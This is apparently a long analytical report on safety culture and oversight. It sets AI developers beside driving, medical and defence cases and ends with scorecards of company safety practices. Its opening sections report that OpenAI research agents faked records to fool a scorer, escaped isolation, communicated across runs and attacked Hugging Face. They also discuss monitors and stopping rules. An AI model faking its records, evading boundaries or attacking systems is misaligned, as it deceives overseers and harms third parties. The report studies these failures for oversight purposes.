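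The most worrying finding for anyone supervising such a test is that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes that the investigators noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But an engineer investigating an alert needs to trust those records. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, so a monitor that reads their reasoning could still have caught them.

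### What the reports leave out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. It also contains no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference, although the company's shorter account quotes several. Hugging Face's report was a few pages shorter and more technical.

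For a study of the organisation, the missing information about decisions matters more than the missing code. The public still doesn't know why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue, or what happened to the observation from late May. OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

METR and Redwood couldn't fill this gap. Their agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned reforms. Wijk and colleagues also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. So the account of what staff knew and when comes from OpenAI alone.

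OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the outside report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge worrying that their work might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and say this affected some judgment calls during editing. This unusually frank admission is a reason to want some investigators whose access doesn't depend on a company's invitation.

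A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators behind *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* had analysed the transcripts with an AI model that had taken part in the attack. If the models had been conspiring against people, this method could have failed badly. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data when their first access proved inadequate. The extra visits made the report much more complete, but it still didn't cover management's decisions.

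### New rules for stopping

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now adding a procedure for misaligned models to its AI safety incident plan.

| Change | What it involves | How it bears on June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | A set response when, for example, a model tries to get round a boundary or communicates with other runs without permission | On-call staff had found both by 27 June |
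| Decision rights | Clear rules on who can pause work, isolate systems, warn affected parties and approve a restart | OpenAI's account doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July |
| 30-minute rule | After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | On 27 June staff confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue |
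| Control Room | A central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision | OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a version from the same model family on 29 July |

The 30-minute rule is the most important change because it makes stopping a test the default, whereas in June the default was to continue. But it covers only the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on the triggers, which OpenAI was still developing in August. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

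By November, a job would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This directly addresses the warning from late May, since the shutdown doesn't depend on a busy team recognising what it has seen.

The list of jobs in OpenAI's Control Room may matter more than the 35 seconds. Responders can't stop a model if they don't know where it is running, and in July they needed nine days after linking the models to Hugging Face to find that remaining version.

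OpenAI estimates that its later chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors in July but didn't run them on these tests. It now requires them for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

The estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about hacking. It may also be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also only helps if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

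When another agent reached the live internet in September, OpenAI did stop the run, which is more than it did in May.

### Were the models too capable, or the controls too weak?

OpenAI argues that its models had become more capable than it had assumed. It says its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", and it calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could not have patched them beforehand, and they found more after it had repaired the first ones.

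In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, a column published a week before the technical report, Albergotti (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "allowed" its models to conspire, and treated the idea that the models were "scarily powerful" as only one way to look at the episode. OpenAI's own report offers plenty of support for the argument that basic controls would have been enough. Many research jobs shared one credential. The supposedly isolated models could use a service that was connected to the internet. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw that was already public.

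OpenAI later found that giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and software setup could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testers have good reason to remove such safeguards, but removing them makes it more important to isolate the test environment.

The models' unexpected ability is a good explanation for the first escape, but it gets weaker with each warning, because by 5 July OpenAI's own responders had documented what these models could do to the service. Better isolation might not have contained the models indefinitely, but OpenAI didn't have to give them access to the same service again. After the breach, it removed the service from that research environment. It could have done so on 5 July, though this would have delayed its research somewhat.

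## What have investigations found in driving, medicine and defence?

Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI or from investigators it invited. Outside bodies sometimes investigate domain developers, which build AI for one critical use, without an invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, can subpoena records after a crash. Its findings on Uber are some of the best evidence available about any AI developer's safety culture.

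### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then switched between several other labels, including bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

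With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to allow for a false alarm and to let the operator take over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber's design didn't brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Other people at Uber knew about this hazard. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's trainers had prepared them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Yet the software Uber put on the road could not account for jaywalkers.

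The car was a Volvo, and its factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber switched that system off during tests because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. The risk of interference was real, but Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and the two systems worked together, so the problem could have been solved earlier.

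### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

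The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that operator error is a product of the working environment. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this principle to AI. Uber's working environment made its operator's error likely. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier and stopped assigning a second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to supervise a mostly competent car alone and sometimes look away from the road to use the tablet. In September 2017, the NTSB had reported on a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver relied too heavily on the car's automation.

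Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. Eighteen cases from so few checks should have suggested that phone use was common, but Uber seems to have treated each one as an individual's misconduct.

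Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. The division had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a cause but treated the missing tests as evidence about culture, because the company had not followed its own rules.

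The evidence for these individual failings is very strong. The conclusion about Uber's culture is a judgment that investigators made after a death, without examining a competitor in the same detail. Some rivals may well have had similar gaps and been luckier.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Any employee could now ask Uber to suspend testing on safety grounds. Uber also created a safety department independent of its development teams and hired specialists to run it, including one from aviation.

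The engineers changed the software to account for jaywalkers and to keep a record of where an object had been when its label changed. They also removed the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, an updated version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

Few of these changes needed a scientific advance. Uber had used two operators until a few months before the crash, and someone could have watched the camera footage at any time.

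The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for setting safety policy, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and training staff. Uber expected this to take until 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. In an interview with the NTSB's chairman, Aurora noted that the board had closed the recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". The rating suggests the system was well designed, but Uber never ran a driverless service under it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked under commercial pressure.

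Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. This gives companies a reason to be candid with it, much as a just culture does for employees. But the board can only recommend changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. At the time, 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. According to a later NTSB summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the assessments were still voluntary, NHTSA still didn't evaluate them, and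 many contained no meaningful safety information.

### What Cruise knew, and what it told regulators

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her as she crossed against the light, and the impact had thrown her in front of the Cruise car. The car stopped after running over her, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

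Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that probably neither the car nor a reasonable human driver would have avoided hitting her. But an alert driver would not have dragged her, because they would have realised they had hit something and stayed put. Cruise's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising that.

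Cruise and GM also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed their report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The report contains an unusually detailed timeline of the night.

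| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issued a press statement that didn't mention the dragging, which the people drafting it didn't yet know about |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video from the car became available, but no employee received a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posted in the emergency chat channel that the car had moved after hitting the pedestrian |
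| 6:28 a.m. | Staff received a link to the full video |
| During the day | Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but nobody mentioned the dragging aloud |
| Into the afternoon | Cruise was still showing reporters a clip that ended before its car hit the pedestrian |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings. Cruise planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it properly. Cruise's chief legal officer went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. Some employees worried afterwards that regulators hadn't understood what happened, but nobody called the regulators back. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and didn't get a copy of the video from Cruise for ten days.

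### Why nobody mentioned the dragging

Early news reports wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident, and the company's leaders were desperate to correct them. This aim was reasonable, but Quinn Emanuel found that the leaders pursued it to the exclusion of everything else. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

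Over 200 people joined Cruise's virtual "war room", but nobody was in charge. Cruise had a written plan for severe incidents, but at least one employee said staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within 24 hours. A paralegal was mainly responsible for writing the crash reports that NHTSA requires, with little supervision from Cruise's lawyers. The reports due after one day and ten days both left out the dragging.

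Uber had no safety plan, and Cruise's staff abandoned theirs when they needed it. An auditor who only checked documents would have caught Uber's problem but missed Cruise's. A realistic drill would probably have shown that Cruise's plan was too laborious.

The investigators didn't find enough evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. They pointed out that it sent NHTSA the full video the same day, and openly discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. But there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging.

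In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what each employee intended. But the law firm was working for Cruise and GM and hadn't interviewed any regulators. A bad video connection also can't explain the omission from the written reports.

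Neither outside firm examined how carefully Cruise built and tested its cars. Exponent excluded safety culture from its work, and Quinn Emanuel left the review of Cruise's safety processes to engineers. Their reports therefore provide good evidence about Cruise's openness and crisis management but little about its engineering culture.

### Small fines and a lost permit

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

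Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle. In a ruling, the CPUC asked why Cruise shouldn't pay more, such as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full details. Cruise eventually paid that amount, $112,500, which was the maximum penalty (Claims Journal (2024)). It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine.

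The conditions attached to the penalties were more demanding. Under its two-year agreement with NHTSA, Cruise had to meet the regulator every quarter and report how many cars it was running, how far they drove, which traffic laws they broke and which software updates would affect their driving. Its agreement with prosecutors required a safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years. Cruise also amended four other crash reports to add detail, which suggests its incomplete reporting went beyond one crash.

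Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and much of the senior leadership left the following month. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" that expansion would take. GM didn't blame the crash, but the long interruption probably made it harder for Cruise to catch up with its rivals.

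### Safety management at today's operators

Companies that run driverless vehicles now describe their safety work in much more detail than Uber did in 2018. Aurora's (2025) report on its driverless trucks has sections on its safety case, safety management system, safety advisory board, incident response and human operators. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published the method behind its safety case. These documents show outsiders what the companies are trying to do, but don't contain the evidence needed to check whether the companies succeed.

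American federal rules still don't require a safety case or a safety management system for driverless cars. In the EU, companies seeking approval for fully automated vehicles have had to show since 2022 that they have a safety management system, which the authorities audit.

Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence of a safety problem. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the school district reported further violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to make it stop driving while it worked on a fix. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled its software.

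Police have had trouble holding anyone responsible when a car without a driver breaks a traffic law. Since July 2026, California has let them issue a notice to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. This gives the DMV a record of routine violations even when there is no crash.

### What medical regulators require

Medical regulators learned early that software can remove safeguards as well as add them. According to Kroll and colleagues, overconfidence in the design of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, led people to discount reports of harm. Its maker had relied on software for protections that an earlier model provided with physical interlocks. Uber made a similar choice when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

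The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device makers to run a quality system. They must control design changes, investigate complaints, correct the causes of faults and audit themselves, and senior managers must review whether the system works. If a radiologist called the company that sorts hospital scans to report a missed bleed, the company would have to record and assess the call as a complaint, whether or not a patient was hurt.

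The FDA's new quality rules took effect on 2 February 2026 and aligned American requirements with the international standard, ISO 13485. They also ended an exemption that had kept internal audits and management reviews out of routine FDA inspections. Inspectors can now see whether managers knew about a problem, which is close to evidence about culture, but auditors who expect the FDA to read their reports may write less frankly.

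Since 2023, the law has also required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of each device's software components. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a threat model as part of the evidence. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks a long delay. The FDA can also ask for a separate analysis of accidental harm, such as a missed bleed after a scanner update.

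These checks have limits. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance often doesn't require a clinical trial, and the FDA usually doesn't inspect the maker's quality system before granting it.

### Do recalls reveal a bad culture?

In a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, Lee and colleagues searched FDA records for recalls of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

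Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of how well the device worked on patients or their data. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. This may be because investors push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also sell more devices, hear from more customers and have more staff to investigate complaints, so they may find more faults.

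Recall counts can make a careful company look worse than a less careful one, because a recall happens only if somebody notices a fault and acts on it. Suppose two companies each sell a device with ten serious faults. One investigates every complaint, finds eight of the faults and recalls the device eight times. The other finds two and recalls its device twice.

The early recalls may also mean either that testing before release was inadequate or that companies watch new products most closely. Some may have nothing to do with AI, for example if a large scanner that includes AI was recalled for a faulty cable. The study is a good reason for more testing on patients before release, but it can't be used to rank companies by their culture. Knowing how long each company took to act after the first complaint would help with that.

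### The Army's memo on Anduril's prototype

In July 2025, the US Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype of its next command-and-control system. The system is supposed to combine data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles so that commanders can decide faster. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

On 5 September, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, called the prototype very high risk in an internal memo. The Army couldn't control which users saw which information, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Some applications from other suppliers hadn't been through a security assessment, and reviewers had found hundreds of flaws in several of them.

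The trade publication Breaking Defense reported on the memo in early October. Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. The Army said the team had dealt with the problems, and it continued to test the system in exercises with the 4th Infantry Division.

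The companies have a fair point, since the memo came less than two months after the contract and a prototype review is meant to find flaws. But access controls and activity logs are basic features of any system that holds military secrets, and they are much easier to build in at the start. It isn't clear from the memo why they were missing. Perhaps the developers were careless, or perhaps they were working quickly because the Army had asked them to. Outsiders can't tell much about the team's culture without knowing what it had planned to do before Chiulli intervened.

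The public also has no way to confirm that the fixes worked. The Pentagon has an independent office that tests major weapons and reports to Congress, but in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut its staff by about half.

### Who can demand evidence and stop the work?

| | Driving | Medical devices | Defence software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence | The NTSB after a crash, NHTSA and some state regulators | The FDA, including through inspections | The military as the customer, and Congress |
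| Who can stop its use | State regulators can suspend permits, and NHTSA can order recalls | The FDA, though companies begin most recalls themselves | Officials who authorise software to run on military networks |
| What US rules require | Crash reports, and permits in some states | A quality system, complaint investigations and security plans | Security approval, and security standards for contractors' own networks |
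| What is mostly left to the company or customer | Safety cases and safety management systems | Clinical trials for many devices | Telling the public what reviewers found |

Medical regulators can demand evidence earliest and most routinely because they don't have to wait for an accident. The best public investigations are in driving, but the NTSB usually starts investigating after somebody has been hurt. The military may see more than either, since it can refuse to use a system it isn't allowed to examine. But outsiders learned of the Army's concerns only because the memo became public.

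A regulator's power to stop a product matters more than its power to fine the maker. Cruise could easily afford its fines but could not run its San Francisco service without a permit. Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for approval before testing, and the governor acted only after a woman died. A state official who had reviewed Uber's plans beforehand might have asked who was checking the operators.

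It is hard to prove that a company follows a practice only because it has to, so the best evidence is what companies did when they had a choice. For every developer that had submitted a voluntary self-assessment, about four had obtained a compulsory permit in California. Uber built a proper safety department only after a fatal crash. The FDA had published advice on medical device security for years before Congress made the main requirements compulsory. But some companies do more than the minimum. Aurora describes a safety case for its trucks that no federal rule requires, and Uber commissioned an outside review of its own safety after the crash. A recent death or a wish to win customers' trust may be part of the reason.

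A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee honesty either. Cruise was required to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers' reports need only a short, plain description of the incident, so officials who want to check one will have to ask for the logs.

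## How widely have developers adopted these practices?

Officials can demand an AI developer's logs, but everyone else has to rely mostly on what the developer chooses to publish. Several groups have collected and scored this material, and their scores suggest that a few companies do much more than the rest. But the scores depend heavily on documents, and companies may not follow what they have written. Cruise's staff, for example, abandoned the company's written response plan when they needed it.

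### From promises to behaviour

A promise is the weakest evidence that a company follows a practice, because making one takes almost no effort. A published policy is somewhat better evidence, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does later and because California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

Survey answers can reveal things that policies don't, since a good questionnaire covers what staff did. For example, a survey answer revealed Google DeepMind's late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But usually nobody checks the answers. Outside inspection solves this problem for whatever the inspectors can see.

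The best evidence of adoption is what a company does when safety requires a sacrifice. OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a warning in June 2026, but stopped a training run after a warning in September. OpenAI had published its governance framework before both decisions, but nobody could have predicted from it that the responses would differ so much.

Stronger evidence covers fewer companies. Sixteen companies made safety promises to the White House and twelve published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only five answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Investigators with extended access to staff and internal records have examined even fewer frontier developers, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic.

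### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety concerns a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain.

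| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Governance | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
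| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute calculates the overall grade by converting each reviewer's letter grade to a number. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0, and a plus or minus changes the number by 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' marks within each domain, then averages the six domains. It evidently rounds down when it converts the result back to a letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+, 0.04 short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, but one sentence in the institute's report lists its grade as a C+.

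The overall grades also depend on which domains are included. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the grade, and no company got more than a D+ for it. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's to about 2.4, a C+. A hospital choosing software to draft discharge notes might reasonably care more about the other five domains. But existential safety also covers how well companies monitor and control models during internal use, which proved very important in July.

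Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. For risk assessment, the reviewers looked at tests that companies had run on their current models and ignored promises about future ones. OpenAI came slightly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind because it tested for a wider range of risks. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials compare people's results with and without the model's help. The reviewers also found almost no independent audits of the companies' tests.

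Meta was the only company whose overall grade rose between the two editions. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means little because it missed a C+ by only 0.02. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military work, which could lower a company's grade even if its testing and governance hadn't changed. xAI's fall is more informative because the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and it didn't answer the survey, although it had answered earlier ones.

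The institute's announcement of the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reported that the gap between the three leading companies and the other five was widening. By July, Meta had narrowed the gap slightly, while xAI and DeepSeek had fallen further behind.

The index is seriously limited because its evidence ends before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's two pauses, the firing of its three safety researchers and the arrival of embedded assessors. The grades therefore leave out most of what outsiders now know about how these companies behave under pressure.

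### What companies commit to in their safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete account and 100% for an exemplary one. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process, and these four parts count equally. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of its scores on the four parts (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI got 33% and G42 got 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

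These scores look very poor partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. Nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their methods, and some equivalent methods for AI may not exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. For governance, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies therefore can't easily argue that most of these governance commitments are impractical, because some competitor has usually made them already.

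The same calculation shows a weakness in the method, since a company could triple its score in a week by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks, even if its staff didn't change how they work.

Two of the criteria concern culture directly. On one of them, risk culture, NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%. Its framework describes making risk part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

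Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can safely report breaches of the framework. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promises a way to take reports about that officer to the board. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because it refers to a policy on raising concerns in its framework but doesn't promise there to protect people who use it.

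Developers' whistleblowing scores depend heavily on which document the scorers read. The Future of Life Institute scored OpenAI's policy far above xAI's, while the framework study ranked xAI higher. Both results can be correct, because xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers but hasn't published a policy that explains how, while OpenAI publishes a detailed policy separately. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them.

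Auditing looks especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors in AI risk management. G42 scored highest on external audits because it promised one every year. Its high scores should be treated with some caution, though, because Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, helped write G42's framework.

The study also compared new versions of two frameworks with the old ones. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils that shared responsibility for safety decisions with "appropriate governance function". A company might have good reasons for such changes, but neither company explained them clearly. Anthropic did publish a long explanation when it gave up its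 promise to pause unilaterally. The study's scores for Anthropic are based on its policy before that change.

### The promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. The administration did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept them.

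Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI got a yes on 25 of the 30 (83%) and Apple on four (13%). The average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

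The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues asked whether each company described its security practices for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the weights to staff who needed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven earned none. Together, the sixteen companies earned eight of 48 possible points, or 17%. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

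A company could score zero and still have protected its weights, because the companies had promised to protect them but not to publish evidence that they were doing so. Some barely developed models, and a detailed description of a company's protections could help a thief. Still, for each question at least one company had found something it could safely publish. Amazon later devoted nearly three pages of its safety framework to security, including the encryption standards it uses, and got the highest score for security measures from Stelling and colleagues.

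The watermarking results, by contrast, overstate adoption. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, which makes this look like the promise they kept best, but eight of the sixteen passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still good. A company could therefore get full marks for watermarking and none for protecting model weights, even though neither commitment had much to do with its work. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does. They also want governments to specify what counts as keeping a commitment, and companies to publish what they have done, for example within six months.

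SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to publish these protections. OpenAI would probably earn the insider point today because its 2026 governance framework includes staff screening and monitoring. But the law probably doesn't cover most of the eleven companies with no points, since few of them train models large enough to qualify.

Voluntary openness has meanwhile declined. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, tracks a separate transparency score for developers of general-purpose models. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study now, companies might well score lower on some promises simply because they publish less.

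### Ordinary companies that use AI

None of these scorecards covers the company that sells scan-sorting software or the hospital that buys it. The best broad evidence on such organisations comes from a survey of business leaders that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. It covered many industries and regions but not China, and its questions were about "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness as well as safety.

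Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, and the share with nobody in charge of AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. Information security teams were most often responsible for AI governance, at 21%, while 17% of organisations had created a role specifically for it. Organisations' average score on a maturity scale from 1 to 4 rose from 2.0 to 2.3. At level 2, a company is still working its practices into the organisation, so most of these policies were probably quite new to the employees expected to follow them.

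Organisations also became less confident about handling incidents. About 8% reported an AI incident in each year. Among those, the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that rated it "good" fell from 39% to 24%. The share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50% over the same period. Lower confidence could be a sign of learning, because a company that has dealt with four incidents has a better idea of how well its plan works than a company that has dealt with one. These percentages also describe a small group, which would be only 80 organisations if 1,000 had answered.

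Organisations paid much more attention to cybersecurity than to physical harm. In the survey, 72% considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk and 61% were actively working on it, while 7% considered physical safety relevant and 5% were working on it. Low concern about physical safety is reasonable for an online retailer, but the survey mixes retailers with hospitals and power companies, so it can't show whether the organisations that could physically hurt someone are taking enough care.

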